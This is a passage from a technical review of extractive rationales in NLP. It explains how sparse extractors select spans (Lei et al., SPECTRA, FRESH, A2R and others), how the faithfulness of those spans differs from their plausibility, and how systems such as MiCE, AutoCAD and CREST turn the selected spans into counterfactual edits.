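# Faithfulness of extracted rationales used to choose input edits

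## What would it mean for a rationale to guide an edit faithfully?

In natural language processing, a rationale is a subset of the words in an input text, offered as the basis for a model's prediction about that text. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) trained a pair of neural networks to select rationales without showing them human examples. They wanted rationales to be short, which they assumed would let people interpret them, and to be enough on their own to produce nearly the same prediction as the full text. Other researchers have since used rationales to choose which words to edit. If a rationale marks the words a prediction rests on, those should be the words to rewrite to change the prediction. It is not obvious that they are, and much of the difficulty is in defining what it means for a prediction to rest on certain words.

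*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) illustrates the difficulty with an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." A sentiment classifier, a model that labels reviews positive or negative, mistakenly labels this one negative, although the reviewer liked the film and wanted more of it. Someone might want to know why the classifier went wrong, or might want a version of the review that it labels positive.

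### One model or several

The extractor reads the whole review and selects the rationale, such as the single word "disappointed". The predictor is a classifier that receives only the selected words and returns a label. The target model is the model whose prediction we want to explain or change; it may or may not be the extractor and predictor together. An editor replaces the selected words, usually to move the text towards a label chosen in advance (here "positive"). Finally, a judge, another classifier, labels the edited text to determine whether the label has changed.

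Terminology varies between papers. Lei and colleagues call the extractor a generator and the predictor an encoder. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human-annotated rationales, uses "encoder" for the extractor instead. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer "highlights" to "rationales", because "rationale" suggests a human intention behind the selection.

The number of models filling these roles varies widely. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) uses one fixed classifier as both target model and judge, picks the words to change from that classifier's gradients (a measure of how sensitive its output is to each word), and trains a separate editor. *CREST* (Treviso, Ross and colleagues, 2023) uses a trained extractor with its own predictor, a separate editor, and, for its main measure of success,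 an off-the-shelf classifier that had no part in selecting the words. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) uses a single language model to label a text, edit it and label the result. In one variant, the model also names the important words before editing them.

The choice of judge matters because an outside judge's label can change when the target model's prediction does not. If the editor changes "disappointed" to "pleased", for example, an outside judge might well call the new review positive while the target model still calls it negative.

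### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

The film review shows how plausibility and faithfulness can differ. In the story, the word "Iran" is associated with negative reviews even more strongly than "disappointed" is, partly because people also write "not disappointed". Changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" turns the prediction positive. But the extractor was trained on human highlights, and human annotators avoid citing a country's name as a reason for a bad review, so it selects "disappointed". Readers find this rationale plausible because mistaking a mild complaint for a damning one is an understandable error, but it doesn't faithfully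 explain the negative prediction. "Iran" would have been a faithful rationale, and a developer would need to see it even though it seems implausible.

Agreement with human highlights therefore cannot test faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that the test should not use correct labels, since explanations of wrong predictions should be as faithful as explanations of right ones. Checking whether explanations improve people's decisions does not test faithfulness either. Their counterexample is an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights go with correct outputs, even though every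 highlight would be a false claim about the model.

Jacovi and Goldberg think no method is likely to be strictly faithful. An explanation only approximates what the model does, so it loses information and will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for one region of inputs but not another. A rationale for the review can also be partly faithful, as when it contains only "disappointed" but the classifier gives that word some weight and "Iran" much more.

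### Deleting, rewriting and masking

To find out what a word contributes, one has to change something, and there are several things one can change.

Deletion removes the selected words and gives the target model what is left. Rewriting replaces them with other words, which may themselves affect the prediction. Ross and colleagues consider the new words an advantage of edits, because they show how the original word would have to differ, whereas a highlight can only include a word or leave it out.

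Changing the mask leaves the text as it is and alters which of its words the predictor receives. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a procedure that does this. A user picks words that they think support a different label. If the predictor returns that label from those words alone, the procedure searches for the smallest addition from the same text that restores the original label. Deletion also withholds words from the predictor, but the extractor then reads the shortened review and may select different words, such as "Iran". A change of mask overrides the extractor's selection.

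A toy target model can illustrate the comparison. It adds up invented scores for the words in the review: +3 for "interesting", −6 for "Iran", −2 for "disappointed" and 0 for every other word. It labels a review negative if the total is below zero and positive otherwise. This review scores −5, so the model labels it negative.

| Selected word | Only this word kept | Word deleted | Word rewritten |
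|---|---|---|---|
| disappointed | −2, negative | −3, negative | "pleased" (+2): −1, negative |
| Iran | −6, negative | +1, positive | "Hawaii" (0): +1, positive |
| the | 0, positive | −5, negative | "superb" (+6): +1, positive |

(A human reader may find "only pleased that it's so short" ruder than the original. The toy model does not register this, and real classifiers may not either.)

The mask procedure uses the same numbers. The model predicts positive from "interesting" alone. Adding "disappointed" leaves the total at +1, so the label stays positive, while adding "Iran" brings it to −3 and restores the negative label.

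The toy model is simpler than a real one because each word's score doesn't depend on the words around it. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests which erase words rely on a similar assumption, that different parts of the input contribute independently. This may not hold in a neural network, where "disappointed" can contribute differently after "not" than after "only".

### Enough, decisive, used

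When people say that a rationale explains a prediction, they may mean any of three things. Here, *f*(*x*) is the label the target model gives to the text *x*, and *r* is the rationale.

- The rationale is enough for the prediction: *f*(*r*) = *f*(*x*).
- Changing the rationale changes the prediction: a given rewriting of *r*, with the rest of *x* held fixed, produces a text *x*′ for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*).
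- The model used the rationale to reach the prediction.

The first two claims concern different inputs. Testing whether the rationale is enough means deleting the rest of the review, while testing whether changing it changes the prediction means keeping the rest. In the toy model, "disappointed" passes the first test because it yields a negative label alone. It fails the second when replaced with "pleased", because "Iran" is still in the review and still yields a negative label. A stronger replacement, such as "superb" at +6, would outweigh "Iran" and pass. DeYoung and colleagues say that rationales should by definition be sufficient for a prediction but may not be comprehensive, meaning that other evidence for the same label may remain outside them. They therefore measure the effects of keeping only the rationale and of removing it separately.

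*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (2023) draws the same distinction in causal terms. The probability of sufficiency is the probability that adding the feature would have produced the label, among cases where the feature and label are both absent. The probability of necessity is the probability that removing the feature would have removed the label, among cases where both are present. For the film review, sufficiency concerns adding "disappointed" to non-negative reviews that lack it. Necessity concerns removing it from negative reviews that contain it, which is much closer to the editor's situation.

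The claim that the model used the rationale has no equation, because it is about how the model got from the text to the label, and more than one process might produce the same labels. It is also only loosely related to the other two claims. The toy model uses "disappointed", which moves the total by −2, but changing the word to "pleased" does not change the prediction. The model does not use "the", but replacing it with "superb" makes the prediction positive, entirely because of the new word.

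Researchers do not always distinguish these claims. Kalyvas and colleagues define faithfulness as the flip rate, the share of edited inputs whose predicted label differs from the original prediction. This measures whether changing the text changes the prediction, but most readers will take "faithfulness" to refer to what the model used. Kalyvas and colleagues are more careful in their conclusion, where they treat such edits as useful behavioural evidence but warn against taking them as direct access to the model's internal reasoning. In their paper on social attribution, Jacovi and Goldberg go further and separately list the beliefs a highlighted passage might give a reader, including that it supports the decision, that it suffices for the decision, and that it contains all the information behind the decision.

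Using a rationale to choose edits relies on the second claim. The editor rewrites only the words the extractor selected, so changing those words must be able to change the prediction. Extractors, however, learn mainly to satisfy the first claim. In the training loss used by Lei and colleagues, one term penalises the distance between the correct answer and the prediction made from the rationale alone, and others penalise long or scattered selections. No term measures how the prediction changes when the rationale is altered within the review. If both "disappointed" and "Iran" accompany negative reviews in the training data, an extractor could do well by selecting either.

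A rationale guides an edit faithfully only if the target model relied on the selected words to make its prediction and the editor changes that prediction by rewriting only those words. A rationale's sufficiency does not guarantee either condition.

### What the edits are for

How faithful a rationale needs to be depends on how the edited text will be used. Treviso and colleagues name three uses: explaining predictions, testing models, and training them.

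An edit that serves as an explanation shows why the model chose one label rather than another. Ross and colleagues give the example of a question about where to find a clean pillow case that is not in use, to which the answer is "the drawer". The words "not in use" explain why the answer is not "on the bed", while "clean" explains why it is not "in the laundry hamper". An ordinary highlight does not specify the alternative answer, so it cannot distinguish these two explanations. For an edit to serve this purpose, the target model itself must judge whether the label changes, and the change must also show something about what that model used in the original text.

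For a test case, an evaluator instead needs two similar texts that a competent person would label differently, to see whether the model's prediction also changes. If it doesn't, the edit has exposed an error. For this purpose, it doesn't matter what the model used in the original text, and to some extent it doesn't matter how the editor chose which words to change.

Training data also needs correct labels, so an edit that explains a model well can do harm when used for training. Ross and colleagues warn that adding such edits to the training set without care could reinforce the faults they expose. In the film review, changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" reveals why the classifier went wrong. Adding both versions to the training set under the classifier's own labels, negative for Iran and positive for Hawaii, trains the next classifier to make the same mistake. If a person instead labels both versions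 positive, the pair trains it to disregard the country.

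## How does a sparse extractor choose its spans?

Most extractors learn to select words using only labels as supervision, so their choices depend on what the training procedure rewards and, to a surprising degree, on chance variation between training runs.

### From text to mask to label

The extractor turns each word of the text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the word and its context. It computes a score from each vector and uses the scores to produce a mask *z*, which has a one or a zero for each word. Multiplying the text by the mask keeps the words marked 1 and blanks out the rest. The predictor then assigns a label to the masked text. Training compares this label with the correct one and adjusts both the extractor and the predictor to reduce the error.

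Lei and colleagues developed this design on beer reviews whose writers had also rated each beer's appearance, smell and palate. For a review *x* with correct rating *y*, training minimises the average of this cost over the masks the extractor might draw:

cost(*z*, *x*, *y*) = ‖enc(*z*, *x*) − *y*‖² + λ₁‖*z*‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared difference between the correct rating and enc(*z*, *x*), the rating predicted from the selected words. In the second term, ‖*z*‖ is the number of selected words, so λ₁ is the penalty for each word. The third term counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, and λ₂ is the penalty for each switch. One unbroken span in the middle of a review adds two switches whatever its length, while three isolated words add six.

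These penalties can lead the extractor to select words that don't help the prediction. Suppose it has selected two words with one unselected word between them. Selecting the middle word adds λ₁ to the total penalty but removes two switches, which subtracts 2λ₂. If 2λ₂ is larger than λ₁, selecting the middle word lowers the total penalty, even if the word is "the". An editor that later rewrites the span may also rewrite "the".

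Lei and colleagues tested the selections on 994 reviews in which annotators had marked the aspect each sentence describes. When the extractor selected 14% of words for appearance, 96.3% of them fell in sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate, each with 7% of words selected. A baseline that picked words by attention weight, a measure of how heavily a network draws on each word, reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. The extractor was good at finding the right sentence, but these figures don't measure whether it found the right words within that sentence, which an editor needs.

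### Why a mask of ones and zeros is hard to train

A neural network learns by computing a gradient, which measures how its error would change if each of its weights changed slightly. Suppose a word enters the mask when its score exceeds 0.5. Raising the score from 0.30 to 0.31 does not change the mask, the predicted label or the error, so the gradient is zero. At 0.5 the error jumps, so the gradient is undefined. The gradient therefore cannot be used to tell whether the score should rise or fall. Trying every mask is infeasible because a beer review of average length (145 words) has about 4 × 10⁴³ possible masks.

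Lei and colleagues sample masks instead, using a method known as REINFORCE. The extractor assigns a probability *p*(*z*|*x*) to each mask, and the gradient of the expected cost with respect to the extractor's weights θ can be rewritten as

E[cost(*z*, *x*, *y*) · ∂ log *p*(*z*|*x*)/∂θ]

This expression uses only the value of the cost, not its gradient through the mask. Training draws a few masks, computes the cost of each, and makes the higher-cost masks less probable relative to the lower-cost ones. But each mask gets a single cost, so if a mask of twenty words happens to contain "disappointed" and the prediction is good, the other nineteen words share the credit. It takes many samples to identify which word improved the prediction.

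Lei's model gives erratic results. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), Jain, Pinter and colleagues trained it five times on short film-review sentences, changing only the random seed that sets the starting point. When the extractor kept the highest-scoring 20% of words, the model's F1 score for classification, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from 0.47 to 0.84.

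Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, replace each yes-or-no draw with a variable that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. They start from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and has two shape parameters, *a* and *b*, that the extractor sets for each word. A draw takes three steps from a uniform random number *u*:

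- *k* = (1 − (1 − *u*)^(1/*b*))^(1/*a*), which turns *u* into a Kumaraswamy value;
- *t* = *l* + (*r* − *l*)*k*, which stretches the range slightly beyond 0 and 1, for instance from *l* = −0.1 to *r* = 1.1;
- *h* = min(1, max(0, *t*)), which sets everything below 0 to 0 and everything above 1 to 1.

With *a* = *b* = 0.5, a draw of *u* = 0.1 gives *t* ≈ −0.06 and drops the word. A draw of 0.9 gives *t* ≈ 1.08 and keeps it. A draw of 0.5 gives *t* ≈ 0.575, so the predictor receives the word's vector scaled by that amount. About 16% of draws come out at exactly 0 and 21% at exactly 1. Because only *u* is random, the error changes smoothly with *a* and *b* for the draws in between, and ordinary gradients work.

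The probability of a zero also has an exact formula, which Bastings and colleagues use to compute the expected share of selected words. They can then aim for a chosen share by adjusting the length penalty automatically during training, whereas Lei and colleagues fixed the penalty in advance. On the beer reviews, Bastings and colleagues' model had a precision of 98.1% for appearance and 89.8% for palate, compared with 94.8% and 80.5% for their own version of Lei's model at the same selection rates.

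Guerreiro and Martins (2021) remove the random draws in *SPECTRA*. Their extractor assigns a score *s*ᵢ to each word and a bonus *r* to each pair of neighbouring words selected together, then looks for the highest-scoring mask *z* whose entries sum to at most a budget *B*. If every entry must be 0 or 1, the exact solution has the same flaw as the 0.5 threshold, because it stays the same until another set of words scores higher and then changes all at once. They therefore allow entries between 0 and 1 and subtract ½‖*z*‖² from the total score, a technique called LP-SparseMAP.

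If two words have scores of 0.9 and 0.7 and the budget is one, the exact solution gives the first word all the weight. The modified problem gives the words weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and raising the first score to 1.0 shifts them to 0.65 and 0.35. Because the weights respond to small changes in the scores, gradients can pass through. When the scores differ by 1 or more, the weaker word gets a weight of zero. Partial weights complicate editing, however, because someone has to decide whether a word with a weight of 0.4 is in the rationale.

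FRESH, the method of Jain and colleagues, avoids the gradient problem by not training the extractor and predictor together. They first train a classifier on full texts and use its attention weights or gradients to score each word's importance. A simple rule then selects either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken span of a set length. Finally, they train a new classifier, the predictor, on the selected words alone. On the film-review sentences, FRESH with attention scores reached an F1 of 0.81, with a range of only 0.80 to 0.82 over five seeds. However, the importance scores come from the first classifier, so the predictor has no influence on which words are selected. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that it is not easy to tell why their method selected a particular rationale.

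Comparisons between these designs depend heavily on who ran them. Jain and colleagues report an F1 of about 0.60 for a variant of Bastings's model on the film-review sentences, while Guerreiro and Martins report 0.80 for the same design. Jain and colleagues did not search for good training settings for the model and cut its selections to a fixed length at test time. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully and kept its original test-time rule, which they found critical to its performance. Even then, the model's overlap with human highlights on beer reviews ranged from 0.00 to 0.90 across five seeds, against 0.56 to 0.68 for SPECTRA. On hotel reviews, its average overlap was higher than SPECTRA's, at 0.52 against 0.37.

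### What the budget decides

The film review from the previous section can be cut to ten words: "Interesting movie about Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose an extractor gives "disappointed" a score of 0.9, "short" 0.7, "only" 0.6, "Iran" 0.5, "interesting" 0.4 and "so" 0.3. "Movie", "that" and "it's" get 0.1 each and "about" gets 0. A budget of 30% allows three words, and 50% allows five.

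| Selection rule | Budget of 30% | Budget of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring words | only, disappointed, short | interesting, Iran, only, disappointed, short |
| Best unbroken span | Iran, only, disappointed | Iran, only, disappointed, that, it's |

An editor restricted to the rationale can replace three of the original words in one case and five in the other, even though the text and the extractor's scores are the same in both.

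The toy target model from the previous section (+3 for "interesting", −6 for "Iran", −2 for "disappointed") still scores this review at −5. If an editor can change only the three highest-scoring words and uses neutral replacements, it can raise the total only to −3, and the label stays negative. With five words, it can replace "Iran" with "Hawaii", which raises the total to +1. Someone comparing only the flip rates might conclude that the second rationale was more faithful, although only the budget had changed.

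The selection rule also affects which words are chosen. At 30%, the unbroken span includes "Iran" because it is next to "only" and "disappointed", although "short" has a higher score. SPECTRA's bonus for neighbouring words can have the same effect. Before the smoothing step, the three highest-scoring words total 2.2 plus one bonus, and the span totals 2.0 plus two bonuses, so the span scores higher whenever the bonus is larger than 0.2.

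Researchers rarely base the budget on anything about the target model. Jain and colleagues set it to the average length of human rationales, rounded to the nearest ten percent, or to 20% where they had none. Guerreiro and Martins used 20% for film reviews and news, 15% for hotel reviews and 10% for beer reviews.

A larger budget can add many words to a rationale that people did not highlight. Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, ran one method on beer appearance ratings at budgets of about 10%, 20% and 30%. The share of human-highlighted words that it selected rose from 54.9% to 92.0% and then to 94.8%. The share of its selected words that people had also highlighted fell from 96.5% to 86.2% and then to 59.3%. The last increase mostly added words that no annotator had marked, and an editor would have been free to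 rewrite all of them.

### How an early choice becomes permanent

The extractor and the predictor each learn from the other's output, so a bad start can leave both stuck with a poor choice of spans. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu et al., 2021) calls this interlocking and illustrates it with a two-sentence text whose first sentence is the better guide to the label. If the extractor starts by selecting the second sentence, the predictor learns to read only that one. The predictor then performs badly when it receives the first sentence, so training pushes the extractor to keep selecting the second.

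They give example losses for the four possible combinations:

| | Predictor fitted to sentence 1 | Predictor fitted to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor selects sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Extractor selects sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

The lowest loss is 1. In the bottom right corner, though, the loss is 2, and it rises to 10 if only the extractor changes or to 20 if only the predictor changes.

Changing the extractor gradually doesn't help either. Let *p* be the probability that the extractor selects the first sentence. A predictor fitted to the second sentence has an expected loss of 2 + 8*p*, and one fitted to the first has 20 − 19*p*. With the better predictor at each *p*, the loss rises from 2 at *p* = 0 to about 7.3 at *p* = 2/3, then falls to 1 at *p* = 1. Training that starts at *p* = 0 and lowers the loss at each small step therefore never reaches *p* = 1.

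Yu and colleagues prove that the loss curve has this shape in general. For any fixed predictor, the expected loss is a straight line in the selection probabilities. Taking the lowest loss across all predictors at each point gives a concave curve, which has its low points at the ends. At each end the extractor always makes the same selection, and training may settle on a poor one. Removing the random sampling doesn't solve this, because the predictor still never learns to use a sentence with zero weight. FRESH avoids this particular problem because its predictor has no influence on the selection.

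The words selected for editing may therefore partly reflect chance during training. If "disappointed" and "Iran" both predict negative reviews, the extractor may keep selecting whichever word it happened to select more often early on.

Yu and colleagues' remedy, A2R, adds a second predictor during training that receives every sentence, weighted by the extractor's selection probabilities, so no sentence with some probability of selection is completely unseen during training. Later results for A2R conflict. Yuan and Yu reproduce results in which it beat Lei's design on all three beer aspects, with overlap scores of 41.2 against 32.0 for smell. But Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, found slightly lower overlap with human highlights for A2R than for Lei's design on both of their datasets.

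### Larger encoders, worse selections

A stronger language model can make a worse extractor. When Yuan and Yu put BERT, a widely used pretrained model, into Lei's design, overlap with human highlights for beer smell fell to 32.0, from 41.8 with a small recurrent network trained from scratch.

Some of the selected spans were close to meaningless. In 47.7% of test reviews, the prediction was correct even though the rationale contained at most a fifth of the words that people had highlighted and at least 30% of the rationale was punctuation, prepositions, pronouns, articles and conjunctions. The predictor can evidently learn to predict correctly from such spans, perhaps because the choice of spans itself reveals the label.

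Yuan and Yu trace the problem to how BERT builds its word vectors. Each layer mixes in information from the rest of the text, and by the last layer the vectors within a sentence are very similar. This makes it hard for an extractor to tell a word like "disappointed" from a comma. When Yuan and Yu summed the variance of the vectors across words, the total was far smaller at the final layer than at the others in every pretrained model they tested.

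PLMR selects words partway through the network. In a twelve-layer BERT, the first seven layers choose the rationale and discard some irrelevant words, and the remaining layers make the prediction. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text so that it doesn't adapt entirely to poor early selections. At a 10% budget, PLMR's overlap with human highlights was 64.0 for smell and 56.8 for appearance, compared with 49.1 and 39.0 for the best earlier method using BERT. The higher overlap shows that the rationales became more plausible, but not whether the selected words are the ones to edit.

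Dai and Goebel (2026) argue in *Learn from A Rationalist* that the same circular dependence between extractor and predictor, which they call a "chicken and egg" problem, is worse for small models. In their method, REKD, a small extractor and predictor learn from a larger pair that is already trained. The small extractor learns to match the larger extractor's selection probability for each word, and the small predictor learns to match the larger predictor's label probabilities.

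Both pairs handle the mask with another workaround, the straight-through Gumbel-Softmax. It adds random noise to the scores and rounds the result to 0 or 1 for the prediction, then computes gradients as if it had not rounded. On film reviews, with about 10% of words selected, REKD raised average accuracy over ten runs from 0.881 to 0.906 for one small BERT model and from 0.863 to 0.892 for a smaller one.

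Dai and Goebel report accuracy instead of overlap with human highlights because a faithful rationale can look implausible, as "Iran" does in the film review. But accuracy from the selected words measures only whether those words are enough for a prediction. REKD also makes the small extractor's selection depend on a larger extractor, so the small one may select a word partly because the larger one did, even if another word would have been better for its own predictor.

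Brinner and Zarrieß give up the separate extractor altogether. Their rationalized transformer predictor is a single model that classifies the full text and, in the same pass, gives every word a weight between 0 and 1 for each possible label. To produce smooth spans, it computes two numbers per word, a strength *w*ᵢ and a reach σᵢ, and sets the weight of word *j* to

*m*ⱼ = sigmoid(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ · exp(−*d*(*i*, *j*)²/σᵢ))

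where *d*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the two words and the sigmoid function squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. A word with a long reach raises the weights of its neighbours too.

Training then fades words towards a blank in proportion to these weights and runs the altered text through the same model. It favours weights for which the highlighted words alone yield the correct label and the remaining words do not. The model learns to classify only from full texts, so it cannot adapt to a poor selection and reinforce it. Because fading is gradual, training needs no sampling.

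On film reviews, Brinner and Zarrieß report an overlap with human highlights of 0.544 for their model and 0.508 for Lei's design. Removing the highest-ranked words lowered the probability of the correct label by an average of 0.851 for their model and 0.210 for Lei's. On abstracts from invasion biology, the overlap was 0.416 for their model and 0.270 for Lei's, and the probability fell by 0.697 and 0.367 respectively. Measuring the fall in probability somewhat favours their model, which is trained to produce much the same effect. On the abstracts, Lei's design was better at preserving the prediction when only the highest-ranked words were kept.

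The rationalized transformer predictor ranks words but does not set how many belong to the rationale. Brinner and Zarrieß average several of their scores over nineteen cut-offs, from 5% to 95% of the text, but an editor would still need to pick one cut-off to decide which words to edit.

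## How are the chosen spans turned into edits?

An extractor marks spans in a text but supplies no new words, so most systems replace each marked span with a blank, put the desired label in front of the text, and have a language model fill the blanks. The marks limit where the text can change, but the language model can sometimes reverse the sentiment of a review even when the blanks are in odd places.

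### Filling in the blanks

Take the shortened film review, "Interesting movie about Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", and suppose the rationale consists of "only disappointed" and "short". The editor receives this:

positive: Interesting movie about Iran, [blank 1] that it's so [blank 2].

The editor might write "really pleased" in the first blank and "moving" in the second, which gives "Interesting movie about Iran, really pleased that it's so moving." The words outside the blanks, including "Iran", stay the same. Neighbouring chosen words share a blank, which the editor can fill with one word or many, so an edit can change the text's length as well as its wording.

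MiCE, AutoCAD and CREST, the three systems compared here, all use a version of T5 as the editor. T5 is a language model whose original training included filling gaps like these, but it has to learn separately to treat the word "positive" at the front as an instruction.

### How the editor learns to obey the label

All three systems train the editor to restore missing words in ordinary texts. This avoids the need for pairs of original texts and rewritten versions with a different label, which are expensive because people have to write them. For a negative review, training blanks out some words, such as "disappointed", puts "negative" at the front, and rewards the editor for producing the missing words. Over thousands of reviews, the editor learns which words tend to fill a given gap in a review with a given label.

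The editor's training therefore includes no examples of edits. When a user changes the label from "negative" to "positive", the editor fills those gaps as it did in training, with words that would be likely if the review were positive.

An editor can fill many blanks with words that fit the target label, even where the original words had little to do with the label. In "Interesting movie [blank], only disappointed that it's so short", the missing words are "about Iran", which express no opinion. An editor told to write for a positive review could still insert "that I absolutely loved". The restoration task doesn't measure whether the target model relied on the original words.

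In *AutoCAD*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2022) give an example of what they present as a plausible edit made after their method had misidentified the rationale. A negative review describes an actor who is "great fun to watch" in a film that is "only mildly diverting". In the positive version, the actor is great fun to watch "even if the movie is only mildly diverting". The editor kept the faint praise and changed only the words that connect the two halves.

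Putting the label at the front of the editor's input makes edits smaller. When Ross and colleagues left it out of both training and editing for MiCE, the normalised edit distance for film reviews averaged 0.369. With the label in both stages, it averaged 0.173. Nearly every edit changed the prediction in both cases because MiCE tries many candidates, but an editor given the target label can succeed with fewer blanks.

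An editor may also learn to ignore the label, because the surrounding text is often enough to guess the missing words. To prevent this, Wen and colleagues add a second term to the training loss. Let *z* be the missing words, *x* − *z* the text with blanks, *y* the correct label and *ŷ* any other label. The two terms are

L₁ = −Σₜ log *P*(*z*ₜ | *z*₍<ₜ₎, *x* − *z*, *y*)

L₂ = −Σ_*ŷ* Σₜ log(1 − *P*(*z*ₜ | *z*₍<ₜ₎, *x* − *z*, *ŷ*))

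and the total is L₁ + αL₂. The first term rewards the editor for restoring the original words under the correct label, and the second penalises it for producing them under a wrong one. Suppose the editor gives "disappointed" a probability of 0.6 under "negative" and 0.5 under "positive". L₁ is 0.51 and does not depend on the second probability at all. L₂ is 0.69, and falls to 0.05 if the editor lowers that second probability to 0.05.

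The penalty makes sense only for words associated with a label. If the missing word is "the", it is equally likely in a positive or negative review, so penalising it under "positive" would teach the editor to avoid a word the sentence needs. Wen and colleagues found that the two terms gradually came into conflict when blanks were placed at random. Placing blanks over words associated with a label therefore helps the editor learn, whether or not the target model relies on those words in a given text.

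### MiCE, AutoCAD and CREST

**MiCE** starts from a fixed target model. For each word, it computes the gradient of the model's score for a label with respect to the word's vector, sums the absolute values, and blanks out the words with the largest sums. During the editor's training, the share of blanked words varies randomly between 20% and 55%. The label placed in front of each training text can be either the correct one or the target model's prediction, so an editor can be trained without labelled data.

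MiCE then searches for a small edit that gets the desired label from the target model. It uses binary search to choose what share of the words to blank out, between 0% and 55%. Such a search might try 27.5% first, then about 14% if an edit succeeds or about 41% if none does. MiCE tests four shares in each round and samples fifteen ways of filling the blanks for each. The target model labels every candidate, and MiCE carries the three with the highest probability of the desired label into the next round. The search ends when the target model returns that label, or after three rounds.

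The first round can produce 1 × 4 × 15 = 60 candidates, and each later round 3 × 4 × 15 = 180, so the target model may label up to 420 versions of one review. Ross and colleagues report that editing a review of around 230 tokens takes about 15 seconds on average. They acknowledge that part of a successful edit might have been enough to change the prediction, so even this search doesn't guarantee that every change was necessary.

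Edits to different sets of words can also change the same prediction. Ross and colleagues ran MiCE on 76 film reviews for which human edits had changed the target model's prediction. MiCE changed all 76 predictions too, but on average its edits covered only 29.8% of the original words that people had changed.

**AutoCAD** also ranks words by gradient, using a classifier trained on the original data. It blanks out a fixed share of the highest-ranked words, without a search, and has the editor fill the blanks. It discards the result if the same classifier does not assign the desired label. The edits are meant to be training data for other models.

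Wen and colleagues select rationales only from texts that the classifier labels correctly, because they assume it is then more likely to have relied on the right words. They recognise that the classifier may have learned misleading patterns from its training data. This restriction is a reasonable precaution for making training data, but it would be a poor rule for explanation because it excludes mistakes such as the negative label on the film review. A correct label also does not show that the classifier used the right words, since it could label a negative review correctly because of the word "Iran".

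**CREST** replaces the gradients with a trained extractor. Treviso and colleagues train SPECTRA on the classification task with a fixed budget, mask the words it selects, and have the editor fill them in. CREST doesn't search over mask sizes, so the budget largely determines how much of the text changes. The edit distance on film reviews averaged 0.33 with a 30% budget and 0.66 with a 50% budget.

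Some edits at 30% are neat. In one, a review that called a film "terrible" and "pure trash" now calls it "worth seeing" and "very funny", although the reviewer is "still screwed up from it" in both versions. Other edits change much of the content. One reviewer enjoyed a scene of physicists playing badminton and "loved the sweaters", but in CREST's negative version the reviewer "watched the zombies". With so many changes in one text, it is hard to tell which ones reversed the label.

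### Who supplies, who writes, who judges

| System | Supplies the spans | Writes the new words | Judges the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiCE | Gradients of the target model (RoBERTa-large) | T5-base | The target model, throughout the search |
| AutoCAD | Gradients of a RoBERTa-large classifier | T5-large | The same classifier, as a filter afterwards |
| CREST | SPECTRA extractor built on T5-small | T5-small | A separate RoBERTa-base classifier in the main evaluation; the extractor's own predictor as an optional filter |

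(RoBERTa is a pretrained language model similar to BERT.)

MiCE uses the same model to select the spans and test the edits, so a successful edit at least shows how the target model behaves. In one of Ross and colleagues' examples, changing the rating at the end of an enthusiastic review from 7/10 to 4/10 turns the prediction negative. The rest of the review is still full of praise, so an outside judge might well have called the edit a failure. But the edit is useful to a developer because it suggests that the model may ignore the prose when a review contains a number.

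CREST's main evaluation instead uses an outside classifier. This is suitable when the edited inputs will serve as test cases or training data, but it does not show that the prediction of CREST's own predictor has changed.

The extractor's own predictor and the outside classifier sometimes disagree. With a budget of 30%, the outside classifier gave the desired label to 75.8% of CREST's edited film reviews. When Treviso and colleagues kept only the edits that had received that label from the predictor, the figure rose to 86.4%, so about one in seven of these edits still failed with the outside classifier. For SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, the figure after filtering was 96.4%.

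Comparisons between the systems need some care for the same reason. Treviso and colleagues had annotators rate edits of 50 film reviews from 1 to 5 for how clearly they expressed the new label. CREST's edits averaged 4.06, MiCE's 2.76 and human edits 4.60. But this version of MiCE blanked out a fixed 50% of words and did not check its edits against a target model, so it lacked the search the original method relies on.

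### Training an extractor on its own edits

Treviso and colleagues also use the edits to train a new extractor and predictor, in a method they call CREST-Rationalization. Each training example is now a pair, consisting of an original text *x* with label *y*_f and an edited text *x̃* with label *y*_c. The same model processes both. In the factual flow, it selects a rationale *z* from the original and predicts a label *ŷ*. In the counterfactual flow, it selects a rationale *z̃* from the edited text and predicts a label *ỹ*. The loss is

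L = L_f(*y*_f, *ŷ*) + αL_c(*y*_c, *ỹ*) + λΩ(*z*, *z̃*)

The first two terms penalise wrong labels in the two flows. The third is the agreement term:

Ω(*z*, *z̃*) = ‖*z* − *z*\*‖² + ‖*z̃* − *z̃*\*‖²

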